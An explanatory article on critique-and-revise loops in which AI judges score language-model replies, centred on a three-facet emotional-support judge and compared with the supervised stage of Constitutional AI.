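# Critique-and-revise loops with separate AI feedback on each facet of a reply

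## How a language model can judge and rewrite a reply

In a critique-and-revise loop, a language model writes a reply, a judge (usually another language model) checks it, and the first model rewrites it to address the judge's objections. Some versions judge each reply on several criteria separately, such as empathy and coherence, and send back only the criteria that the reply failed. In *Muffin*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of loop on replies to people in emotional distress, with at most two rewrites per reply.

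### Drafts, critiques and revisions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It produces a whole passage by repeating this prediction. The text it starts from is called the prompt, which in a chat system contains the conversation so far and any standing instructions. The model's response also depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. People can therefore change the output by training the model further, which changes the weights, or by changing the prompt, as a critique-and-revise loop does.

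The first reply is the draft, and a critique is a statement of what is wrong with it. The model then writes a revision from a prompt containing the conversation, the draft and the critique. It generates the revision by predicting text, as it did for the draft, but from a longer prompt. Nothing limits the changes to the faulty sentence, so the revision can also alter parts of the draft that were fine.

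A vague critique such as "Be more helpful" is hardly useful. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, prompted for critiques that were actionable (they name a change that would probably help) and specific (they point to the phrases that need changing). Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, split a critique into units, one per flaw, each recording the flaw's location, nature, severity and fix, and the criterion it violates. *CriticGen* (2026) describes a model that takes one criterion at a time and returns a score from 0 to 5, a reason for the score, an edit instruction and a rewritten answer.

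*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared asking a model to improve its reply with telling it what was wrong, using 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. A judge model checked every version of a reply against a checklist for that problem, which averaged about ten yes-or-no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, satisfied the entire checklist on 29.5% of its first answers. This rose to 31.3% after four more turns in which the model had to find its own mistakes, and to 94.7% when the prompt listed the items it had failed. The 94.7% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of critique, because the same checklist supplied both the corrections and the final score, and most items derive from reference answers, so a failed item can reveal part of the answer. The gap is still very large, which suggests that these models could fix far more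 mistakes than they could find on their own.

### What kind of judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores replies. There are two common ways to make one. The one that takes less work is to prompt a model with the criterion, the conversation and the reply, and ask it for a decision. The other is to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on correctly labeled examples, so that it becomes a classifier, which outputs one of a few fixed answers.

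The prompted judge needs no training data and can use any available frontier model. A judge trained on enough examples from the domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this trade-off for judging websites. The balance has shifted toward prompting over time. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model because it classified support replies more accurately than a prompted GPT-4 did in the winter of 2023–24. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised as recently as September 2026) advises that leading models now get so much training for judging that most people don't need to build their own judge, unless the task depends on private information.

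Cost is the main reason to use an AI judge. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. A loop may also need several judgements while someone waits for a reply, and a panel of people could not supply them that quickly.

An AI judge of this sort is easy to confuse with a preference model, which also reads a reply and produces a score. A preference model learns from comparisons. People (or, in some systems, another AI) see two replies to the same prompt and choose one, and training adjusts a score r(x, y) for reply y to prompt x until the scores predict the choices. In the standard version, which Lambert derives in full, the probability that reply a beats reply b is

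P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the comparisons, where r is the score, x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function.

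The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding five to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3.2 does not by itself mean that a reply is good enough, and two very bad replies can be two points apart. A designer who wants to accept or reject a single reply has to use other evidence to set a threshold. A single score also gives the model no guidance on what to revise, because a reply may score low for being cold, wrong or too long.

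The categories of judge are less separate than they once were. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts current judges into prompted language models, scalar reward models (the preference models just described) and generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a preference. Some generative reward models work from an explicit list of criteria. The loop needs a judge that can assess one reply on its own, against a named criterion, and produce output that can be used in the next prompt.

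### The loop

A facet is one criterion that the judge assesses separately. A verdict is the judge's pass or fail decision on one facet of one reply. A judge that covers several facets is called the feedback module, and the acceptance rule combines its verdicts into a single decision to accept the reply or revise it. The strictest acceptance rule is the all-must-pass rule, which rejects a reply if it fails any facet. A round is one revision followed by one new judgement, and the revision budget is the maximum number of rounds per reply.

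Let x be the conversation so far, y_0 the draft reply, y_t the reply after round t, and T the maximum number of revision rounds. There are K facets, and v_t[k] is the verdict on facet k of y_t. Under the all-must-pass rule, the loop runs as follows.

```
y_0 = draft(x)
t = 0
loop:
    for k = 1 to K:
        v_t[k] = judge(k, x, y_t)            # pass or fail
    if v_t[k] = pass for every k:
        return y_t                           # exit 1: accepted
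    if t = T:
        return y_t                           # exit 2: budget exhausted
    c_t = critique of y_t on the failed facets
    y_(t+1) = revise(x, y_t, c_t)
    t = t + 1
```

The draft is judged before the first round, so with K facets and a limit of T rounds, the loop produces at most T + 1 replies and K(T + 1) verdicts. For three facets and two rounds, the maximum is three replies and nine verdicts. If the draft passes at once, the loop needs only one reply and three verdicts.

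The loop ends when the judge accepts a reply or when the rounds run out. In the second case, the program returns the latest version even though the judge has just rejected it, and the person reading it cannot tell that it was rejected. A designer could instead return the version that failed the fewest facets or pass the conversation to a human. This choice deserves careful thought where a bad reply can do harm.

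The `revise` function here gives the model only the latest reply and its critique. Madaan and colleagues also kept all the earlier drafts and critiques in the prompt, so that the model could avoid repeating a mistake. This history makes the prompt longer each round, but without it the second revision could bring back a fault that the first one removed.

### One conversation through the loop

An invented example has three facets (empathy, communication skill and coherence) and a budget of T = 2. In the context x, someone writes that their father moved into a care home last month, and that they sleep badly and feel guilty every evening. The model's draft, y_0, is: "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that the evenings are hard. You should set fixed visiting days and keep your phone out of the bedroom."

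The draft passes on empathy because its first sentence responds to the feeling, and on coherence because all of it is relevant to what the person wrote. It fails on communication skill because it gives advice, and the person described a situation without asking what to do about it. Advice without permission is a fault in the coding scheme that Wang and colleagues took from motivational interviewing, a counselling method. Under the all-must-pass rule, one failure is enough for the program to build a critique, c_0: "The second sentence gives advice that the person has not requested. Keep the acknowledgement and invite them to say more."

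The revision, y_1, reads, "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that the evenings are hard. What goes through your mind when the guilt comes?" The judge checks all three facets again, including the two that had already passed, because the new sentence could have made either of them fail. All three pass, so the loop ends at the first exit with t = 1 and one round left.

If the revision had opened by asking about the person's mother, it would have fixed the fault in communication skill but introduced one in coherence, and the second round would have started from a critique of coherence. If y_2 had failed on anything, the loop would have ended at the second exit with that fault uncorrected.

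The verdicts depend on the conversation, x, as much as on the reply. If the person had ended their message with "what would you do?", the same draft could have passed on communication skill, because the same coding scheme treats advice on request as good practice. A judge that saw only the reply could not tell these cases apart.

### Drawing several drafts, and training

A simpler way to use a judge is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N drafts from the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the best one is returned. Like the loop, this doesn't change the model's weights. But the drafts are written independently and the scores are used only to choose among them, whereas in the loop the model writes each new reply using the previous one and its critique.

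A rise in the share of accepted replies after two rounds of revision does not by itself show that the critiques helped, because some of the rise may come from having had three tries. Suppose that each draft has a 75% chance of passing, whatever the conversation. At least one of three independent drafts would then pass 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98% of the time, without any critique. In practice the gain is smaller because some conversations are harder than others, but there is still a gain. Only a comparison with three fresh drafts can show how much of the rise comes from the extra tries.

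On mathematics problems, revision has not done especially well against sampling independent solutions. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that revises a solution until the model reproduces it unchanged, then starts a fresh one. At equal compute, it matched majority voting over independent solutions on three of five benchmarks and trailed by up to 7.3 percentage points on the other two. On the 500 problems of MATH500, both approaches reached about 84.6%, while a variant that only revised its starting solutions got 81.5%, though it used less compute. It is unclear how far these results carry over to conversation. Comforting replies can't be counted in a vote as mathematical answers can, so a judge still has to choose between drafts.

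Reinforcement learning instead uses a judge to train the model. The model writes replies to many prompts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The effect lasts, so the model can answer without the judge once training is over. A critique-and-revise loop doesn't change the weights. After the conversation, the model that gave unrequested advice about the care home is just as likely to draft unrequested advice for the next person.

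### Improving a reply, or making text to train on

Used directly, the loop improves an answer before anyone sees it. This requires no training run and no access to the model's weights, so it works with models that a company offers only through a paid API. But every reply that fails its first judgement takes extra time and computation, for as long as the system is in use.

The loop can also produce training data. Its final replies to many prompts can be used to fine-tune a model to write such replies directly, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did in *Constitutional AI* with replies that a model had revised to be less harmful. A rejected draft and its accepted revision also form a comparison of the kind that preference models learn from. The verdicts can be used for training even without revisions. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues had each support model write ten replies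 per conversation and trained it to make the ones that passed more likely than the ones that failed. Lan and colleagues used revisions to train the critic. They had four models write eight revisions each from every critique, and kept a pair of critiques as training data only if the one labelled better also led to better revisions on average.

A judge's errors do more harm when a model is trained on the loop's output than when the loop only revises replies on the spot. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased, and training does not average out a consistent error. Suppose the judge passes any reply that opens with a stock phrase of sympathy. A loop running on the spot will let such replies through one at a time, but a model trained on the loop's output will learn to open that way and will keep doing so after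 the judge is removed.

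## The three-facet loop for emotional-support replies

Wang and colleagues built their feedback module to catch replies that sound supportive but can leave a person feeling worse. In one example, someone writes that their fiancé left the day before and that they have nobody to talk to because family and friends disliked him. One dialogue model recommended therapy for people in bad relationships, which shows hardly any empathy. Another expressed sympathy but then suggested asking the fiancé's family about it, which doesn't fit the situation. A third told the person to talk to their parents, though they hadn't asked for advice and had just said they couldn't talk to their family.

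### One flaw as grounds for rejection

Wang and colleagues call a reply unhelpful if replies of its kind consistently have negative effects in support conversations. They count every other reply as helpful, even one that has no effect. A dull reply can therefore pass all three facets, because a pass means only that the judge found nothing harmful.

The all-must-pass rule is based on communication research, notably Brant Burleson's, which suggests that an unhelpful message often has just one flaw. But the rule is justified only if most messages with one flaw are unhelpful, and that doesn't follow even if most unhelpful messages have only one flaw.

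Other research does support treating particular behaviours as faults. *Dysfunctional Social Support*, an article on support at work, reviews repeated findings that help can add to a person's strain. Many explanations involve threats to self-regard, such as insults or unwanted help. In *Consoling the Bereaved*, 105 bereaved young adults ranked advice as generally unhelpful, along with remarks that played down their feelings. These findings are weaker support for the idea that one such fault cancels out an otherwise good reply.

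### Empathetic expression

The empathy facet is based on a framework that Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed with clinical psychologists in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). The framework covers three ways a supporter can show empathy: expressing warmth or concern (an emotional reaction), showing an understanding of what the person feels (an interpretation), and asking about something the person has not mentioned (an exploration). Each can be absent, weak or strong. If someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack, "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation and "This must be terrifying" is a strong one.

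A reply fails the facet only if all three are absent, so even a weak exploration such as "What happened?" is enough to pass.

The labelled data consist of 3,081 pairs of a Reddit post and a reply to it. Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers by phone to label these as part of a larger set of about 10,000 pairs. Average agreement between two workers was good for a judgement as subjective as empathy, with a kappa of 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

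In the original scheme, a reply that only gives advice or facts counts as having no empathy. Wang and colleagues thought this too harsh when the person had asked for advice. They used GPT-4 to find posts that asked for information or suggestions, explicitly or implicitly, and then checked by hand whether the replies gave reasonable ones. Replies that did so now count as empathetic. A reply that offers only unrequested advice still fails on empathy, and it also fails on communication skill, so the two facets overlap.

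The labels describe the empathy a reader can find in the text. Sharma and colleagues note that the person in distress may perceive it differently, but they considered asking that person difficult and ethically risky. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), which uses the same Reddit pairs, cites a finding that models tend to ignore the message a reply responds to. A judge with this weakness would reward sympathetic phrases whether or not they suited the message.

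### Communication skill

The skill facet uses codes from motivational interviewing. For *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums*, Welivita and Pu (2022) hired 12 trained counsellors to assign one of 15 codes to each of 17,261 sentences. The sentences came from professionals answering questions on the website CounselChat and from ordinary Reddit users replying to people in distress.

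Four of the codes count as failures: advising without permission, confronting (which includes arguing and blaming), giving orders, and warning. Wang and colleagues pass everything else, including behaviour the method recommends, such as sympathy, encouragement and advice on request, and neutral behaviour, such as asking questions, giving information and talking about oneself.

The counsellors found these codes hard to apply. In the first stage, two of them chose the same code for only 41% of the sentences, a kappa of 0.34. The most reliable coders then settled the disagreements, usually by choosing between the two codes already proposed, and the final kappa was 0.55. Among the pairs that coders most often confused on the CounselChat sentences were advice with permission and advice without it. This matters because a pass or fail verdict can depend on that distinction.

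Professionals also broke the rules about as often as Reddit users did. By Welivita and Pu's counts, about 22% of the counsellors' coded sentences fall under one of the four failing codes, compared with 21% of the Reddit users'. Counsellors who gave advice did so without permission 77% of the time. Welivita and Pu regard this as the counsellors' mistake, but the code could also be too strict for a website where people post questions to get answers.

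Welivita and Pu's coders labelled single sentences, but the judge reads whole replies. Many replies open with sympathy and end with advice, and the sentence labels don't show how to classify such a reply as a whole.

The judge passes replies that use self-disclosure. Wang and colleagues noticed that BlenderBot, a small dialogue model, often wrote that it had been through something similar, and it passed 90% of the time on communication skill without any special mechanism for it. They accept that a conversation full of such remarks may not be very supportive. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that self-disclosure is common between peers but discouraged by professional norms. A language model's claim to have been through something similar is also false, and none of the three facets covers truthfulness.

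### Coherence

The coherence data come from ESConv, a collection of about 1,000 support conversations. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, recruited crowdworkers as both supporters and help-seekers. Supporters had to pass a training course, and 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Help-seekers talked about real problems, three quarters of them current. They rated the supporter's messages during the conversation and reported how strong their emotion was before and after.

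ESConv is still widely used. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, counted 330 citations of it by June 2025. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* uses ESConv as its public sample of real support conversations, but cautions that the supporters are trained peers, not professionals.

Wang and colleagues took about 4,000 replies from ESConv and labelled all of them coherent. They then made two incoherent versions of each, one by substituting a reply from another conversation and one by having GPT-4 change its key words. In one original reply, a supporter asked a tired person what had happened and why they were tired. In GPT-4's version, the supporter asked why the person wanted an explanation when they were exhausted.

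Two thirds of the resulting 12,000 examples are therefore incoherent, many of them blatantly. A judge can do well on this data and still miss the subtler failures of real dialogue models. This seems to have happened in one of the published cases. A woman whose partner may be cheating says she isn't comfortable giving him an ultimatum, and a model called MultiESC replies that she should give him one. The judge failed this reply on empathy and communication skill but passed it on coherence.

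### The judge

The judge is the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training only small matrices added to the frozen original weights. The same model judges all three facets, with a separate prompt for each.

They set aside a tenth of the labelled examples as a test, and ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the original LLaMA on it for comparison. The accuracies, in percent, were:

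| Facet | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic expression | 81.88 | 69.58 | 19.09 | 83.50 |
| Communication skill | 69.56 | 79.01 | 84.96 | 90.43 |
| Coherence | 33.47 | 78.76 | 33.31 | 92.98 |
| Aggregate | 57.11 | 78.01 | 59.08 | 90.72 |

The fine-tuned judge's aggregate score of 90.72% is the share of single-facet verdicts it got right. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the final decision to accept or reject a reply, which requires three such verdicts. The aggregate figures match the average of the three rows above, weighted by dataset size (about 3,000, 17,000 and 12,000 examples), and the examples come from three separate datasets, each labelled for its own facet.

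Accuracy also depends on how common each answer is. Only a third of the coherence examples are coherent, so a judge that passed every reply would score about 33%, and GPT-3.5 did no better. Coherence accounts for most of GPT-3.5's low aggregate accuracy. On communication skill, the original LLaMA scored 84.96%, the same as a judge that passed every reply.

The fine-tuned judge's result on empathy is its least impressive. The original LLaMA's accuracy and F1 score (a measure that here gives passes and failures equal weight) exactly match those of a model that always gives the same answer and is right 19.09% of the time. Always giving the opposite answer would have scored 80.91%, less than three points below the fine-tuned judge. The fine-tuned judge does better on F1, with 74% against GPT-4's 62%, so it has learned to tell passing replies from failing ones to some extent.

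The comparison with GPT-4 is now dated, and Wang and colleagues say they did not put much effort into the prompts. GPT-4 also received only a prompt, while the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same conventions as the test, such as the rule that talking about oneself is acceptable.

Wang and colleagues checked the judge's final decisions separately. They sampled 200 replies, some from ESConv and some written by models, and had an annotator decide whether each was unhelpful. The annotator and the judge agreed on 88%. In most of the 24 disagreements, the judge had rejected a reply that the annotator found acceptable. A strict judge is safer here because a needless revision usually does less harm than a hurtful reply.

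The judge can be right to reject a reply but fail it on the wrong facet. In another published case, someone says that they were a burden to their former girlfriend and will be one to any woman they meet. A model called KEMI answers, "That is a great attitude to have," and adds that they will find someone better. The judge rejected this reply for poor communication skill but passed it on coherence. This doesn't matter if the verdicts are used only to separate good replies from bad ones. In a revision loop, however, the model would get feedback to improve its communication skill and might well keep the absurd opening.

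### The main method: training small models

The study is mostly about training five existing dialogue models, among them a BlenderBot with only 90 million weights, to favour the replies that the judge accepted. With N = 10 replies per conversation, the loss to be minimised is

L = (1 / 2N) Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) max(0, −(l_i − l_j) · (P_i − P_j + λ)).

Here l_i is 1 if the judge accepted reply i and 0 if it rejected it, P_i is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of that reply, and λ is a margin of 0.01. If two replies have the same label, l_i − l_j is zero and the pair contributes nothing, so a conversation whose ten replies all pass or all fail has no effect on this part of the training. For an accepted and a rejected reply, the loss stays above zero until P is at least λ higher for the accepted reply. A second loss with equal weight rewards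 the model for predicting the human supporter's actual reply, which keeps it from drifting too far from human examples.

The share of replies that passed all three facets rose modestly for every model. BlenderBot gained the most, going from 64.83% to 71.26%, and KEMI the least, from 70.90% to 72.33%. When the judge scored all ten of a model's candidates instead of its single reply, the gains nearly disappeared for three of the five models, including MultiESC, which went from 60.83% to 60.87%. Wang and colleagues explain that the training mainly moves acceptable replies to the top of the candidate list and removes few bad ones.

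They also trained one model, a variant of BlenderBot, on each facet separately. Its replies generally overlapped more with the human supporters' words when it was trained on all three facets than when it was trained on only one. Training on communication skill alone had almost no effect, probably because about 90% of the model's replies already passed on that facet, leaving few rejected replies to learn from. Word overlap is a poor measure of how comforting a reply is, though, since a good reply can use entirely different words.

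Human annotators also saw some improvement. Four of them compared 100 pairs of replies for each of three models, without knowing which reply came from the trained version. On general helpfulness, they preferred the trained version in 41%, 31% and 24% of pairs and the original in 13%, 18% and 12%. The rest were ties.

### Adding the loop to GPT-3.5

The revision loop appears only in an appendix. To try their feedback module on GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues revised the model's replies without training it. The revision prompt listed the failing facets, and the loop stopped when all three passed or after two revisions. They write that more revisions are possible but two were enough to show the effect.

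The same fine-tuned LLaMA scored the results. The pass rates, in percent of all replies, were:

| Replies | Empathy | Skill | Coherence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 92.20 | 84.02 | 91.28 | 75.57 |
| After one revision | 99.16 | 92.51 | 93.81 | 88.27 |
| After two revisions | 99.73 | 96.98 | 95.64 | 93.65 |

The first drafts already passed more often than replies from any of the trained dialogue models. Revision cut failures on communication skill, their weakest facet, from 16% to 3%. Empathy failures almost vanished, but that facet is easy to pass, since one sympathetic phrase is enough. Coherence improved the least, with failures falling by half. After two revisions, 6.35% of replies still failed at least one facet, and the loop returned them anyway.

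GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the RefineBench results show the same pattern in a newer model.

The 18-point rise is biased because the same judge chose which replies to revise and scored the revisions. Accepted replies keep their pass, so the overall pass rate can't fall, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with the rate for fresh drafts. If the judge wrongly accepts some kinds of flaws, such as invented personal experiences, the loop can't correct them and the score doesn't reveal them.

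The prompt for the first draft also included a randomly chosen example conversation from the training data, which the prompt for revisions did not. Supporters in ESConv learned a three-stage method that ends with suggestions for action. Liu and colleagues say that these should come only after the supporter has explored the problem, but a random example could still have nudged GPT-3.5 towards giving advice too soon. If so, some of the improvement in communication skill came from dropping the example.

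### What people preferred

Wang and colleagues then had people judge the revised replies. In a random sample of 100 conversations, the loop changed the reply in only 20 to 30, because most drafts passed the first check. The researchers therefore selected 50 conversations in which the replies differed and asked four annotators which reply was more helpful overall. The annotators preferred the revised reply in 31 of the 50 pairs (62%) and the original in 4 (8%), and the other 15 (30%) were ties.

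That is a clear preference for the revisions, and it doesn't depend on the AI judge's scores. But the annotators often disagreed (kappa = 0.32), and the vote-counting rule may also have produced more wins than a strict majority would. In the study's main human evaluation, a reply won if two annotators preferred it and the other two called a tie. If the same rule applied here, some of the 31 wins may have had the support of only half the annotators.

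The 62% also applies only to replies that the loop changed. Multiplying each result by the share of drafts that went to revision (100 − 75.57 = 24.43%) gives an estimate of the effect on all replies.

| Outcome | Share of the 50 pairs | Estimated share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Revised reply preferred | 62% | 15.1% |
| Original preferred | 8% | 2.0% |
| Tie | 30% | 7.3% |
| Draft accepted, no revision | – | 75.6% |

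So people would find about 15% of all replies better and 2% worse, a net gain of 13 points. The AI judge's pass rate rose by 18 points.

The estimate assumes that the 50 pairs are typical of all the replies the loop revised, that every revision changed the text, and that the annotators saw the final version after up to two revisions. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error from chance alone is wide. A 95% confidence interval for the 62% runs from about 48% to 74%, or between 12% and 18% of all replies. For the replies that got worse, the interval runs from about 1% to 5%.

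The difference between 15 and 18 doesn't measure how much the judge exaggerates, because the judge and the annotators counted different things. The judge counted replies that went from fail to pass, about 74% of those revised, while the annotators counted improvements of any size. A revision can be kinder than the draft and still fail, or remove a technical fault that no reader would mind. The human test does suggest that outside readers saw most of the revisions as real improvements.

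It is harder to know whether the revised replies would have comforted anyone. For the main evaluation, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to imagine themselves as the person seeking help, and each comparison took about 40 seconds. Even people who receive support can misjudge its effect. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* cites research on public speaking in which talking about feelings was associated with less fear but not with higher ratings of supportiveness. For ESConv, people in distress rated the strength of their emotion before and after a conversation. Wang and colleagues did not collect such ratings for the revised replies.

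## How constitutional critique-and-revise differs

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used critique and revision to produce training data, and their procedure never checks whether a reply is good enough to leave alone. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful replies, so they replaced the labels with a short list of principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. In the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, a model rewrites its own harmful replies, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewrites. Only this stage contains a critique-and-revise loop. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, an AI compares pairs of replies, and a preference model learns from its choices.

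### From a harmful draft to a training example

Bai and colleagues started from a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, meant to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest from examples.

In one published case, the user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The program then adds a critique request to the conversation, asking the model for specific ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model answers that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program next requests a revision without the harmful content, and the model writes a new reply advising against the idea. Finally, the program replaces the original reply with the revision and removes the critique, so the conversation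 looks as if the model had answered that way from the start. The cycle can then run again on the new reply.

Each of the 16 principles pairs a critique request with a revision request, and the program draws one principle at random for every revision. Many cover harm in general, with slightly different wording. Others cover misogyny, crime or suitability for children, and one concerns whether the reply sounds like "a sensitive friend or therapist". The model sometimes wrote a revision where a critique belonged, so the researchers put worked examples of both in the prompt.

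Each prompt produced four revisions, 731,324 in all. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, on the revisions from all four steps. Their introduction mentions only the final revisions, but their description of the method includes every step. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on two unrevised replies from the helpful model to each of 135,296 ordinary requests.

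The four revisions are not strictly rounds, because no judgement follows them. Many of the critique requests are worded as if the reply has a fault, and four of the 16 ask for the strongest argument against the reply or for improving it. That assumption is fair for a first draft, since the prompts are meant to bring out harm, but much less so for a reply the model has already rewritten.

In another published example of the problem, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision says that stealing is unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this reply "perfect", but the model rewrites it anyway with hardly any change. The third critique says the reply should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth says the discussion of illegality is too intense for young children, although nothing suggests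 that the user is a child, and the final version drops the mention of the law that the third critique had asked for.

### What four revisions did to the scores

Bai and colleagues scored each draft and revision with preference models trained only on human comparisons, so the grader was separate from the model that wrote the critiques. In the three-facet loop, by contrast, one judge both triggered the revisions and graded them. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision in Bai and colleagues' work, as did scores from a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but pure helpfulness scores fell.

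The researchers wanted some of that fall. All the scored replies answer red-team prompts, and a reply that declines to explain shoplifting is less helpful to someone who wants to shoplift. But we can't tell from the scores how much of the fall is intended and how much is a real loss, such as vaguer answers to people with legitimate questions.

Harmlessness scores rose steadily from the first revision to the fourth, but the actual improvement may be much smaller than the scores suggest. Bai and colleagues warn that their preference models become less calibrated at high scores, which is where the later revisions fall. A preference model is well calibrated if, when it gives a reply a 73% chance of beating another, people pick that reply about 73% of the time. When they read samples, they also found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of the later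 ones was less obvious.

Bai and colleagues also tried leaving out the critique and asking for a revision directly. Small models got better harmlessness scores with critiques, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. Critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the revision request. They kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

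Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in conversation. The model from the supervised stage was more harmless than the purely helpful model, but less harmless than a model trained on human judgements of harm, and less helpful than both. It became more harmless than the model trained on human judgements only after the reinforcement learning stage.

### How often a given principle comes up

Random drawing leaves most principles out of any one conversation. The program draws from the full list each time, so a given principle has a 15/16 chance of not coming up at each revision. The chance that it comes up at least once in four revisions is

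1 − (15/16)⁴ ≈ 0.228, or about 23%.

On average, the loop applies only 3.6 different principles to a reply. It would need 47 revisions to have a 95% chance of applying a given principle.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the principles overlap. At least ten of the 16 cover harmful, dangerous or illegal content, and any of these should catch the wifi advice. The chance of drawing at least one of the ten in four draws is 1 − (6/16)⁴, or 98%. Overlap would also explain why Bai and colleagues found that adding principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness score. They expected a longer list to make the revisions more varied, which would help the reinforcement learning stage, but didn't measure this quantitatively. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, found similar redundancy, with 15 of an original 58 principles being enough for an effective constitution.

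Overlap among the principles protects only against faults that many of them cover. Only one of the 16 covers empathy, so a reply that is cold but otherwise harmless would have about a 23% chance of being checked against it. The three-facet loop checks empathy every time.

For training data, though, it matters less whether every principle is applied to each conversation. Each principle guided about 45,700 revisions across the dataset, and the new model learns from all of them together. A user waiting for a reply doesn't benefit from this averaging, which is a good reason to check every criterion when the loop runs live.

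Designers can also pick the criterion to fit the request. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, used a classifier to sort adversarial prompts into themes such as fraud, violence and discrimination. The model then critiqued and revised its reply once, with penal-law articles on that theme in the prompt. For comparison, they ran four revisions with randomly drawn constitutional principles. GPT-5 judged what percentage of the replies to 1,000 prompts was harmful:

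| Model | Original replies | Four revisions, random principles | One revision, matching law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |

The single revision also took less than half the time. But relevance may not explain the whole gap. The legal version's revision request was much more detailed and ruled out encouraging harm even indirectly or in fiction, and adversarial prompts often present a request as part of a story. Delage and colleagues also chose some of the articles with red-team prompts in mind, including those in the dataset they tested on.

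### The two loops side by side

| | Constitutional AI, supervised stage | Three-facet loop on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of criterion | One of 16 principles, drawn at random for each revision | All three facets, every time |
| Test for acceptance | None | Every facet must pass |
| Number of rounds | Always four revisions, with no judgement between them | None, one or two |
| What the model revises | The latest reply, good or bad | Only a reply that failed, with the failed facets named |
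| Use of the result | Training data | The reply itself, with no training |

Most of these differences follow from the last row. Red-team prompts tend to produce bad drafts, so judging whether each draft needs revision would add little, and revising every draft four times is practical because the work happens once, before training. In the emotional-support experiment, about 76% of drafts passed the first check, and the loop's pass rates imply an average of about 0.36 revisions per conversation.

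The constitutional loop is somewhat more robust because it has no judge. When the three-facet judge wrongly accepts a reply, the flaw stays, whereas the constitutional loop revises every reply and has four chances to remove it. A poor critique also does little harm, since large models revised well without one. These advantages probably apply mainly where every reply needs the same kind of change, such as becoming less harmful. In emotional support, the right change depends on the conversation. A verdict on the failed facet can settle whether to give advice, for instance, which a general request to be more caring doesn't.

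Because constitutional critique-and-revise has no verdicts, it also doesn't filter out failed revisions. A reply that is still harmful after four attempts goes into the training data with the rest, and so does a first revision that removed only part of the harm.

The other drawback is over-editing. Even in the three-facet loop, where the judge had rejected every draft that went to revision, annotators preferred the original in 8% of the pairs they compared. Accepted drafts outnumbered revised ones three to one, so revising them too would expose many more replies to that risk. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the constitutional loop an acceptance rule. The model scores its own draft from 1 to 5 on every principle and revises only if some score falls below 3. *Reflect* compares this with a loop adapted from Self-Refine, which used two to eight times as many tokens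 in a single cycle.

With 12 deliberately difficult principles, GPT-4.1 mini's drafts violated a principle in 7.7% of checks. The threshold version cut this to 3.5% and the heavier loop to 1.8%, so more revision helped. With the familiar principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the drafts violated a principle in only 0.27% of checks. The threshold version lowered this to 0.20%, while the heavier loop raised it to 0.60%. If the researchers used 500 prompts here as elsewhere, these three rates amount to 4, 3 and 9 violations in 1,500 checks, so the apparent over-editing by the heavier loop could easily be chance.

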